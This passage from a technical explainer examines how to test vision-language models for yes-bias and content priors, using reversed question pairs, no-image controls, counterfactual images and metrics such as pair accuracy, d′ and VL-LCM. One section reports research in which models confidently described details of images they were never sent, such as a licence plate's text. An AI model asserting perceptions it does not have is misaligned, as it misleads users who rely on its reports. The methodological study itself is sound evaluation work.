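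The researchers also estimated how much favoring one answer lowered the models' scores. They took the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers and moved the cut-off within each group of four questions until the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and that of the larger LLaVA-1.5 from 14.4% to 49.7%. Part of the gain comes from the adjustment itself, because four questions can be split two and two in only six ways, so guessing would score 17% instead of 6%. The rest of the gain suggests that the models often gave "yes" a higher probability where it was correct, even though their final answers didn't show it.

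Newer models have since replaced all of these. Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, tested 11 open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on NaturalBench and other benchmarks. Besides the yes/no questions, they asked each model which of two statements fitted a picture and which of two pictures fitted a statement, then calculated how well these choices agreed with the yes/no replies. They found that consistency was well below accuracy.

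The measure needs no answer key, which makes it useful for new tasks, but it can't distinguish a model that gets everything right from one that gets everything backwards. In the sky and grass example, both would score 1, and a model that always says "yes" would score 0. A model with a content prior would score one half if it relied on the same expectation for every answer, because its answers would be consistent across the two questions but not across the two pictures.

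### Taking the image away

The no-image control asks the same questions with the picture removed, so it can be used even when no picture with the opposite answer is available. It measures how often the model answers correctly without seeing the picture. With reversed questions, the control can also distinguish between the sources of these correct answers. If a model without pictures passes far more pairs than it would by guessing, it is probably using a content prior or some other clue in the text.

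BedBench, the benchmark of cube-built objects from the first section, shows how hard the surviving scores can be to interpret. A program builds each object from 10 to 15 connected cubes, renders it from two opposite sides and records the exact answers. It discards objects that its checks flag as ambiguous from those two views. The table shows three models' accuracy on five of the tasks, with and without the pictures.

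| Task | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the colours | 45.2% → 0% | 52.8% → 0% | 38.2% → 22.0% |
| Judge whether colours connect | 55.2% → 51.0% | 61.4% → 51.0% | 53.0% → 51.0% |
| Judge whether a column exceeds a height | 89.6% → 77.0% | 83.0% → 23.0% | 78.0% → 23.0% |
| Count the cubes | 39.8% → 0% | 35.0% → 0% | 22.2% → 34.0% |
| Count the cubes, correct option always third | 91.8% → 56.0% | 78.0% → 100% | 80.0% → 86.8% |

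All three models still scored 51% on the connected-colours task without the pictures, by giving the same answer every time. The size of the fall therefore depends on which answer a model defaults to. On the column task, Qwen lost 12.6 points and Gemma lost 60 because Qwen's constant answer happened to be the common one. Gemma's larger fall doesn't show that it relied more on the picture, and Qwen was the more accurate of the two with the pictures.

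Asked to count cubes without the pictures, GLM answered 10 every time, which was correct for 34% of the objects. Its answers clearly depended on the image, since its accuracy fell to 22.2% when it tried to count from the pictures.

The zeros are also ambiguous. Without pictures, Qwen reported no cubes and no colours for every object, which is a reasonable way to fill in a form about a missing picture. This is little evidence of what the model would answer by default when a picture is present but difficult.

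When the correct option was always third, 12 open models that were shown the pictures scored an average of 39 points higher on cube counting. Letting the models reason before answering weakened this shortcut, and the average score of the three models tested without pictures fell from 80.9% to 55.3%. Reasoning also lowered their score for counting floors without pictures, from 43% to 32%, because they no longer answered 3 every time.

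### Missing images and instructions to guess

Models don't always report that a picture is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave the text of a Texas licence plate. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

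The researchers then removed the images from six established benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models of the time kept, on average, 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This ratio isn't adjusted for guessing. One of the benchmarks, a radiology test called VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images could keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

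The share of accuracy that models keep without images also varies across models and benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Calculated from these counts, the share ranges from 47% to 75%. The lowest figure is for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a microscopy test, where it answered 32% of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them.

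The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues retested GPT-5.1 with an added sentence telling it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 scored higher in 23 subjects when the image was removed without notice and higher in five when it was told to guess. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that proceeds as if it had the image also draws on unidentified patterns in the benchmark, but they acknowledge that this is an inference. The added sentence also asked the model to give a reason for its answer, so the two prompts differed in more than one way.

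A tester who tells the model that the image is missing may underestimate how much of its score can come from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Other benchmarks give the opposite result. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses 540 images and their original questions from 21 public datasets. Six open models answered 40–69% of these questions correctly with the images and only 5–9% without them. The researchers also generated four sets of harder questions for the same images, and accuracy on these without the images was about 1–9%. They conclude that the questions can't be answered from text alone.

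That conclusion holds only if the models tried to answer. A score of 5–9% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the models were either writing free-form answers or often declining to choose. A tester should therefore keep the replies from a no-image run and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Singla and colleagues also ran the control only on smaller open models, while Asadi and colleagues tested large commercial ones.

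### Filtering out the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues turned their control into a filter called B-Clean. The tester removes the images without telling the models, runs every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark, and discards each question that at least one of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images restored. Optionally, the tester can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and discard any questions it can answer.

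The researchers applied the filter, without the optional step, to MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge. It removed about three quarters of the questions. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
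| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

The order of the second and third models changed on two of the benchmarks. However, the filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right 49% of the time, so luck could account for much of the 77% removed from MicroVQA.

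The filter can also push scores below chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so the model is wrong again whenever it repeats its earlier answer. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that the images misled it. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering.

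Applying B-Clean to reversed questions one at a time would break up the pairs. A model that always says "yes" answers one question in each pair correctly without the image, so the filter would discard every question whose answer is "yes". A model that always says "no" would then score 100% on the rest. Testers can avoid this by discarding a pair only if a model gets both questions right without the image. A group with two pictures hardly needs the filter, because its two halves are identical without the pictures, and a model can get all four answers right only if its replies vary at random.

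### Pictures that contradict expectation

The strongest content priors are the hardest to test with ordinary photographs, because pictures that contradict them are rare. So researchers make such pictures, for example by adding a third leg to a picture of a chicken.

VLind-Bench (2025) checks that a model can state the usual fact and perceive the objects before testing whether its answers follow a picture that contradicts the fact. This helps separate errors caused by a content prior from errors of perception. ViLP (2025) pairs unusual pictures with questions that contain a distracting fact. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) report best scores of 89.4% for GPT-4o on VLind-Bench and 70.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ViLP. They object that both benchmarks put the misleading expectation into the prompt, so an error might come from the wording rather than the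 model's prior about the picture.

Vo and colleagues used neutral questions instead, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They added a leg to each of 91 animals, changed the logos of cars and shoes, added or removed stars and stripes on flags, and altered chessboards and other game boards by a single piece, row or column. They also redrew optical illusions so that the correct answer was reversed. The five models they tested answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered pictures and illusions, the models' average accuracy was 17.05% (2.12% for the animals), and they gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time.

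The models' perfect scores on the original pictures could come from recall and don't establish that the models can count, so some of the failures on the altered pictures may reflect weak counting. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so not all of the pictures were easy. But a model that simply miscounted would sometimes answer six legs for a five-legged dog, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of usual answers to 35.12%. This fits the idea that recognising a familiar scene prompts the usual answer, although counting may also be easier in a plainer picture.

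Altered pictures still need reversed questions, as a yes/no version of the test shows. The researchers asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and similar questions about both the original and altered pictures. Accuracy was 100% on the originals, where the answer was "yes", and 25.11% on the altered pictures, where it was "no". Either a strong yes-bias or a strong content prior (here, the expectation of four legs) would produce this pattern. Asking "Is this an animal with 5 legs?" about the five-legged version would distinguish the two, because a yes-bias would lead to a correct "yes" and a content prior to a wrong "no". The open counting questions can't be answered "yes", so they are better evidence for the content prior.

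Another of their tasks used grids in which the number of marks followed a regular pattern except in one cell. The models had no outside knowledge of these grids, yet they counted the marks in the odd cell correctly only 22.44% of the time. More than half of their wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The misleading pattern was in the image itself, so a no-image control would have missed its effect.

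GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, behaved similarly in a further test by the same researchers. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 300 samples based on ViLP's images. In each sample, the picture, the prompt and common knowledge point to three different answers. If a picture shows a drone with eight propellers and the prompt claims that it has six, a reply of "four" suggests that the model relied on prior knowledge. A separate question, asked without the picture or the claim, checks that four is the model's default answer.

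In most of the models, prior knowledge led to wrong answers more often than the false claim did. Larger models were much less likely to adopt the false claim, but only slightly less likely to rely on prior knowledge. Lu and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, so their results don't show whether those models still have the problem.

### What a full pass still permits

A model that gets all four answers right in group after group is almost certainly using the pictures, but it may be using something in them other than the relation the question is about.

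If a group comes from a public benchmark, the model may have been trained on it and need the picture only to recognise the item. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about them in training. New pictures reduce this risk. Artificial pictures carry another risk, because a model could learn that signs of editing usually mean an unexpected answer. Editing the ordinary picture in each group too, in a way that doesn't affect its answer, removes that clue.

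A more ordinary shortcut is to judge depth by height in the picture. When a camera looks down at a table, objects farther away usually appear higher. Suppose the first photograph shows a cup near the camera and a plate behind it, and the second shows them the other way round. A model that treats the higher object as the farther one passes the whole group by comparing only heights, because it correctly answers "Is the cup closer than the plate?" and "Is the cup farther than the plate?" for both photographs.

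People also use height as a clue to distance, so relying on it isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a fault when the clue misleads, as when the nearer object stands on a pile of books and appears higher in the frame. A model that follows the height rule then gets both questions wrong, even though its answer changes between them.

To test whether a model treats the lower object in a picture as the nearer one, a tester can photograph both depth orders twice, once with the nearer object lower in the picture and once with it higher. Asking both questions about each of the four photographs gives eight answers. A model that relies only on height gets all four right when the nearer object is lower and all four wrong when it is higher. Its average is 50%, the same as guessing, so the tester needs to report the two kinds of photograph separately. Apparent size needs the same treatment, because nearer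 objects also tend to look larger.

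## Scoring the pairs

In a reversed pair of yes/no questions, the correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A model can therefore get both right, get both wrong, say "yes" twice or say "no" twice. Suppose a model answers 200 such pairs, or 400 questions, as follows.

| Outcome | Reply where "yes" is correct | Reply where "no" is correct | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
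| Both right | Yes | No | 70 | 35% |
| Yes-yes | Yes | Yes | 110 | 55% |
| No-no | No | No | 10 | 5% |
| Both wrong | No | Yes | 10 | 5% |

Four scores summarise these counts:

- Single-question accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Each pair with both right adds two correct answers and each repeated reply adds one, so the model gets 260 of 400, or 65%.
- Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right, here 70 of 200, or 35%.
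- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model changes its answer, rightly or wrongly. That is 80 of 200, or 40%.
- The yes-rate is the share of all replies that are "yes", here 300 of 400, or 75%.

The next table compares the example with models that ignore the question.

| | Single-question accuracy | Pair accuracy | Flip rate | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 65% | 35% | 40% | 75% |
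| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin that gives "yes" 75% of the time | 50% | 19% | 38% | 75% |

The weighted coin almost matches the example's flip rate and yes-rate, so those two scores alone cannot show that the model used the question. Pair accuracy does, because any coin, fair or weighted, is as likely to get both questions right as both wrong, whereas the model in the example got both right in 70 pairs and both wrong in 10.

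With 200 pairs, a pair accuracy of 35% has a 95% interval of about 29% to 42%, which excludes the 25% expected from flipping a fair coin. Smaller tests give wider intervals. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, one model's Spatial Consistency Score is 57%, with an interval of 44% to 69%. The tester should calculate the interval from the number of pairs, not questions, because the two replies in a pair are related. Pairs that share a picture are also related, so in that case the tester should treat the picture as the unit.

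Some replies are neither "yes" nor "no". *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical VLMs, excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses for this reason. In a paired test, one such reply makes the pair impossible to score, so reporting these pairs as a fifth outcome is safer than dropping them.

### Recovering the outcomes from published scores

Papers rarely print all four counts, but three of the scores are enough to work them out. Let *A* be single-question accuracy, *R* pair accuracy and *q* the yes-rate. Then

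both wrong = 1 + *R* − 2*A*

yes-yes + no-no = 2(*A* − *R*)

yes-yes − no-no = 2*q* − 1.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, report these three scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of their benchmarks, SugarCrepe, asks about two nearly identical captions for the same image, only one of which is right. On SugarCrepe, the model's accuracy was 57.5%, its pair accuracy 15.2% and its yes-rate 92.0%. Across 910 pairs, this means it got both questions right in 138 pairs, said "yes" to both in 768, said "no" to both in 3 and got both wrong in 1. The model said "yes" to nearly everything, and when it said "no" it was nearly always right. If it had mostly been guessing, as an accuracy of 57.5% might suggest, it would have got both questions wrong in far more than one pair.

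The first formula also limits accuracy to at most (1 + *R*)/2, because the share of pairs with both answers wrong cannot be negative. On MME, a more general benchmark, Chan and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.0% and a pair accuracy of 30.8%. That pair accuracy would allow an accuracy of at most 65.4%, so the two scores must cover different questions or group them differently.

Scoring by pair doesn't always change which model looks best. *VisualFLIP* (2026), which pairs images instead of questions, found that every model had higher accuracy per image than per pair, but the order of the models was essentially the same on both scores. The choice of score matters more when models differ in how strongly they favour one answer.

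### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory was developed for observers who must report whether a faint signal was present. It measures separately how well an observer can tell signal from noise and how readily the observer says "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

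For a reversed pair, the evidence is whatever inclines the model toward "yes". It should be stronger, on average, when "yes" is correct than when "no" is, but the two ranges overlap. Signal detection theory assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve in each case, and that the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold for saying "yes" relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative criterion means that the model says "yes" on weak evidence.

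Both come from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is how often the model says "yes" when "yes" is correct. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often it says "yes" when "no" is correct. In the example, *H* is 180 of 200, or 0.90, and *F* is 120 of 200, or 0.60. The function *z* turns each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, where 0.50 becomes 0, 0.60 becomes 0.25 and 0.90 becomes 1.28. Then

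*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½(1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77.

The theory predicts that the same model with a neutral threshold would answer about 70% of single questions correctly. Its yes-bias therefore lowers its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, and weak evidence causes the other 30-point loss.

A model that always answers "yes" has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, for which *z* is infinite. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, where they asked models whether two photographs showed the same animal. They used the log-linear correction, which adds a half to each count of "yes" replies and one to each total. With 200 pairs, an always-yes model then has a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of about −2.8.

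Two models can have the same sensitivity and very different criteria. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models wrongly report a moment of contact that is missing from a video. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a *d*′ of 0.51, but Qwen's criterion was +0.08 and Gemini's was −0.70. As a result, Gemini answered "yes" for 67% of the videos where the correct answer was "no", compared with 37% for Qwen. Their accuracies, 60% for Qwen and 58% for Gemini, show little of either the equal sensitivity or the difference in criteria.

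Ranking models by accuracy can even put them in the wrong order. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five VLMs whether a street photograph was taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. They report that ranking the models by accuracy reversed their order by sensitivity, because the models differed so much in bias. Similarly, LLaVA's accuracy on SugarCrepe is lower than the example's (57.5% against 65%), but its *d*′ is higher, at about 1.57.

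That 1.57 is fragile, however, because LLaVA wrongly said "no" only four times in 910 questions. Four more such errors would have lowered it to 1.34. It also depends on the evidence following a bell curve even far from its centre, where there are few replies to check. For a model with an extreme yes-bias, *d*′ is better evidence that the model has some sensitivity than of how much it has.

Sensitivity also doesn't measure how the two replies in a pair are related. The hit and false-alarm rates in the example would be the same whether the model got both questions right in 60 pairs and both wrong in none, for a pair accuracy of 30%, or both right in 80 and both wrong in 20, for a pair accuracy of 40%. A tester who reports *d*′ should therefore still report the four outcomes.

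### Estimating how much the model knows

Another approach is to estimate the share of pairs, *k*, for which the model knows the answer. Suppose it gets both questions right in those pairs and gives a constant answer in the rest. The constant answer is right for one question in each remaining pair, so

single-question accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

pair accuracy = *k*.

If the model instead flips a coin for each remaining question, its single-question accuracy is the same, but it gets both right by luck in a quarter of the remaining pairs:

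pair accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Solving these equations for the example gives three different answers.

| What the model does when it doesn't know | *k* from single-question accuracy | *k* from pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a constant answer | 30% | 35% |
| Flips a coin | 30% | 13% |

If either assumption were exactly right, the two estimates in its row would agree, apart from sampling error. The coin assumption fits the example badly. With *k* at 30%, it predicts that both answers will be wrong in 17.5% of pairs, but the example has only 5%. It also predicts as many no-no pairs as yes-yes pairs, but the example has eleven times as many yes-yes pairs. The constant "yes" assumption fits better, but it can't produce any pairs with both answers wrong.

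The results exactly fit a mixture in which the model knows the answer in 60 pairs, says "yes" to both questions in 100 and guesses each answer at random with equal odds in 40. The guesses should give 10 pairs of each outcome, which makes 70 both right, 110 yes-yes, 10 no-no and 10 both wrong. Under this mixture, *k* is 30% (60 of 200 pairs), which is also the share of pairs with both right minus the share with both wrong. The 95% interval for this difference is about 22% to 38%.

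The estimate assumes that a model that knows the answer to one question also knows the answer to its reverse, and that when it doesn't know, it is as likely to get both right by luck as to get both wrong. It also assumes that the model has no consistent misreading, such as mixing up left and right, which would produce wrong pairs that aren't due to luck. "Knows" covers any reliable source of correct answers, including a content prior. If a model always answers that cups are to the right of plates, and this is true in 80% of the pictures, its *k* is 60% by this method even if it ignores the pictures.

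### Why a high flip rate is not knowledge

A model can change its answer on every pair without using any information from the picture. If it always gives opposite answers to opposite questions but guesses which one gets the "yes", its flip rate is 100% and its pair accuracy is 50%, twice the 25% expected from guessing each answer independently. Asking both questions in one conversation makes this easier, because the model's first reply is part of the input for the second question, so each question should go in its own conversation.

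Sun and colleagues, whose test used redrawn visual illusions, call the flip rate "Polarity-Flip Consistency" and the share of pairs with both answers wrong "Coherent but Wrong". The table compares three of the models they tested with the example. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| | Flip rate | Both right | Both wrong | Single-question accuracy | Changed answers that were right |
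|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 40.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 92.3% | 61.2% | 31.1% | 65.1% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.2% | 48.1% | 37.1% | 55.5% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78.0% | 55.7% | 22.3% | 66.7% | 71% |

GPT-5 and the example have almost the same single-question accuracy, but when they get a pair wrong, the example mostly repeats "yes" while GPT-5 mostly gives two consistent wrong answers. Qwen changed its answer more often than Gemini but got fewer pairs right. Qwen's pair accuracy of 48.1% is well above the 25% expected from answering each question at random, but slightly below the 50% expected from a model that guesses but keeps its two answers consistent.

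The last column divides the number of pairs with both answers right by the number in which the model changed its answer. This share is 50% for both a coin and the consistent guesser, so it is useful alongside the flip rate. The estimate of knowledge can fail, as it does for GPT-5. Subtracting both wrong from both right gives 30%, but many of the model's wrong pairs probably came from recalling the famous illusions rather than from bad luck.

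### The lower of two accuracies

Some tests have questions with known answers but no exact pairs. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, propose a score for this case. They tested 29 language models, without pictures, on questions such as whether something that is probable might happen. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no", and took the lower of the two as the "competence floor":

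floor = min(accuracy where "yes" is correct, accuracy where "no" is correct)

bias = accuracy where "yes" is correct − accuracy where "no" is correct.

A model's floor is the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. Always giving the same answer produces a floor of 0, while guessing at random produces a floor of 0.5. Single-question accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 54.8% overall, but it was right 94% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 9.5% of the time when it was "no". Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was 0.675.

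The 200-pair example has accuracies of 90% and 40%, so its floor is 0.40 and its bias is +0.50. That floor is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although the model's average accuracy is 65%. A floor below 0.5 can therefore reflect bias, low average accuracy or both. Hasan and colleagues found that models with a stronger bias had lower floors (a correlation of −0.82), but part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because the floor equals the average of the two accuracies minus half the size of the bias.

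### Opposite consistency from probabilities

The scores so far use only the model's final replies. If the tester can also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no", a pair can show whether the model gave "yes" a higher probability on the question where it was correct, even if it replied "yes" to both.

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* introduced a test called COMFORT, which scores probabilities in this way. For each question it takes the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It then rescales these values so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If *p*(left) and *p*(right) are the rescaled values for two opposite questions about the same picture, the error over *n* pictures is

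√[ (1/*n*) Σ (*p*(left) + *p*(right) − 1)² ].

A perfectly consistent model has an error of 0, because its two values always add up to 1. The researchers multiply the error by 100. They give the scaled error as 100, the worst possible, for an always-yes model and 44.2 for random values.

Rescaling can hide a model's default answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% when "yes" is correct and 80% when it is not. The model answers "yes" to every question, but the rescaled values are 1 and 0, so its error is 0. Something similar may have happened with GLaMM, an open VLM. Its accuracy was 47.2%, the same as always answering "yes" would score. On the simpler of COMFORT's two sets of pictures, its error was 13.7, slightly lower than GPT-4o's 14.2, even though GPT-4o was right 89.2% of the time.

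COMFORT therefore measures whether the probabilities move in opposite directions, which is useful for finding out what information a model holds. It doesn't measure whether a user would get consistent answers. The formula also doesn't take the correct answer into account, so a model that always reversed left and right would have an error of 0.

### A consistency score without an answer key

Gu and colleagues' Vision-Language Logical Consistency Metric (VL-LCM) compares a model's yes/no replies with its choices between statements or pictures.

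For one picture and two statements, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of "yes" to each statement, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the probabilities of choosing each when the model sees both. The score for the first statement is

[ *m*₁(1 − *m*₂) × *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) ]^¼.

The score for the second has the subscripts swapped, and the metric keeps the larger of the two scores. Suppose a model says "yes" to the statements with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and chooses between them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Its score is 0.69. If it became certain of "yes" for both statements, the score would fall to 0, however well it chose between them. With two pictures and two statements, as in NaturalBench, the metric averages four such scores. In two of them, the model chooses between pictures.

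For an ordinary multiple-choice question, the model chooses one of the options and also judges each one separately. To get a high score, it must accept the option it chose and reject all the others.

Gu and colleagues compared the metric with three scores that do need an answer key: ordinary accuracy, a joint accuracy that measures whether the separate judgments together point to the right answer, and F1, which combines those two. The table gives the most accurate model on each benchmark and the metric's correlations with accuracy and F1 across all 11 models.

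| Benchmark | Most accurate model | Its accuracy | Its VL-LCM | Correlation of VL-LCM with accuracy | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegBench (COCO) | InternVL-3.0-8B | 93.2% | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| NegBench (VOC2007) | InternVL-3.0-8B | 95.4% | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| ConBench | Qwen3.0-VL-8B | 76.5% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| MMMU | InternVL-3.5-8B | 57.7% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
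| NaturalBench | InternVL-3.0-8B | 79.8% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| NatConBench | Qwen2.0-VL-7B | 82.3% | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The correlations with F1 are high, but F1 and VL-LCM both use the same separate judgments, so some agreement is expected. Correlation with accuracy is a harder test, and it is only moderate on ConBench and MMMU. VL-LCM scores also tended to be higher for models that less often accepted more than one option, which suggests that the metric partly detects yes-bias.

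The gap between accuracy and VL-LCM is hard to interpret because the two have different chance levels. A model that gave every reply a probability of 50% would, by the formula, score 0.5 on NaturalBench, which is higher than any of the 11 models scored. A model can therefore get a low score by assigning high probability to contradictory answers, and a middling score by favoring no answer.

The researchers suggest using VL-LCM to choose which answers to trust when there is no answer key. They selected answers on which both formats agreed with a probability above 0.5. In most cases where a model's average VL-LCM on a benchmark was above 0.3, more than 80% of its selected answers were correct.

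### Agreement cannot reveal a default

Other consistency tests reword a question and check whether the answer stays the same. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rephrase each question three ways and measured how often a model's answers agreed in meaning. They also restyled pictures, hid objects behind different masks and repeated identical questions.

These tests can reveal that a model is sensitive to wording, but a model that always gives the same answer passes them perfectly. When Chou and colleagues repeated identical questions to BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, each model's answers agreed 100% of the time, because the researchers had set the models to pick the most probable answer. Their accuracy on those questions was only 30% and 40%, respectively. Rephrasing the questions lowered agreement to about 48% for both.

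Training a model to answer consistently doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Chou and colleagues added a small trained module to BLIP-2, which raised the agreement between its answers to rephrased questions from 48.2% to 58.0%, while its accuracy fell from 25.1% to 24.1%. In one of their examples, the modified model answered "stainless steel" to all three versions of a question about copper vessels, scoring 100 for consistency and 0 for accuracy. They describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient.

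They also combine correctness and consistency into one score by taking their harmonic mean. On a balanced yes/no test, a model that always says "yes" would have 50% accuracy and 100% consistency, for a combined score of 67%, while random guessing would score 50%. COMFORT's stability measures also reward constant answers, and its always-yes model gets a perfect score on three of them.

In these tests a change of answer is an error, so "flip rate" can mean the opposite of what it means for reversed questions. *PSF-Med* defines it as the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the reply, so lower is better. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses the term for answers that change when the options are reordered. A model whose answer changes in that test must be wrong in at least one order, so high accuracy limits the flip rate. With reversed questions, high accuracy raises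 the minimum flip rate, and a model that gets 65% of single questions right must change its answer in at least 30% of pairs.

Some changes in a model's answers are random. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* found that reordering the options changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking the same question again. A tester can allow for this by asking each question in two equivalent wordings as well as in reverse. A model that gets the answer from the image should change its reply in 0% of the reworded pairs and 100% of the reversed ones. A model that always gives the same reply changes it in 0% of both kinds of pair, and one that answers by coin flip changes it in 50% of both.

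## What the tests find on left and right, near and far, forward and backward

In several published tests, some models gave the same answer to nearly every question about direction. Most of those models date from 2023 to 2025. Few of the tests report how many pairs a model got fully right, so readers often have to infer from other scores whether it was giving a default answer.

### Left and right

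The most extreme result comes from MATS, a test that *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* introduced in 2025. MATS pairs a statement about a photograph, such as "The red car is left of the blue truck", with a version that inverts the relation, and the model answers TRUE or FALSE to each. The Spatial Consistency Score is a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes. The Incorrect Agreement Rate is the share of plainly false statements that the model calls true.

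| Model | Verdict changes | 95% interval | Agrees with false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.2% | 0.2% to 6.4% | 78% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | 3.1% | 0.9% to 9.9% | 75% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 57.1% | 44.1% to 69.4% | 12% |
| SigLIP-Base | 68.2% | 55.6% to 78.9% | 8% |

The paper wrongly describes the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat as indistinguishable from chance on many relations. Random guessing would change the verdict in half the pairs, and guessing TRUE 78% of the time would still change it in 34%. A score of 1% to 3% is close to the 0% of a model that never changes its verdict. Pair accuracy can't exceed the flip rate, so LLaVA-1.5 got both statements right in at most 1.2% of pairs.

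The intervals are consistent with samples of roughly 55 to 85 pairs per model, and LLaVA-1.5's matches one changed verdict in 84. Samples this small are enough to rule out guessing, but not to rank LLaVA-1.5 against Qwen-VL-chat.

The repeated verdict was probably TRUE, given how often both models agreed with false statements. However, those statements came from a separate set, which included claims about colour and whether an object was present. The Incorrect Agreement Rate also measures agreement only with false statements, so it can't show whether the models agreed more readily with true ones.

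The contrast with CLIP and SigLIP is weaker evidence than it looks. These two models rate how well a text fits an image instead of writing answers, and MATS treated the better-rated of two texts as the model's choice, so neither model could default to "true". If the two texts were a statement and its inversion, the model would accept one and reject the other every time, and the flip rate would be 100%. The published 57% and 68% may therefore be the share of correct choices. Guessing would give 50%, which is within CLIP's interval.

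Telling the models to answer only from the image, asking for YES or NO, and letting them reason first all failed to close the gap. The paper attributes the failure to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, because it may reward agreeableness. But LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat also differ from the other two models in architecture and in how they answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. A fairer test would offer LLaVA-1.5 the same choice between two statements.

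### The same pictures in eight wordings

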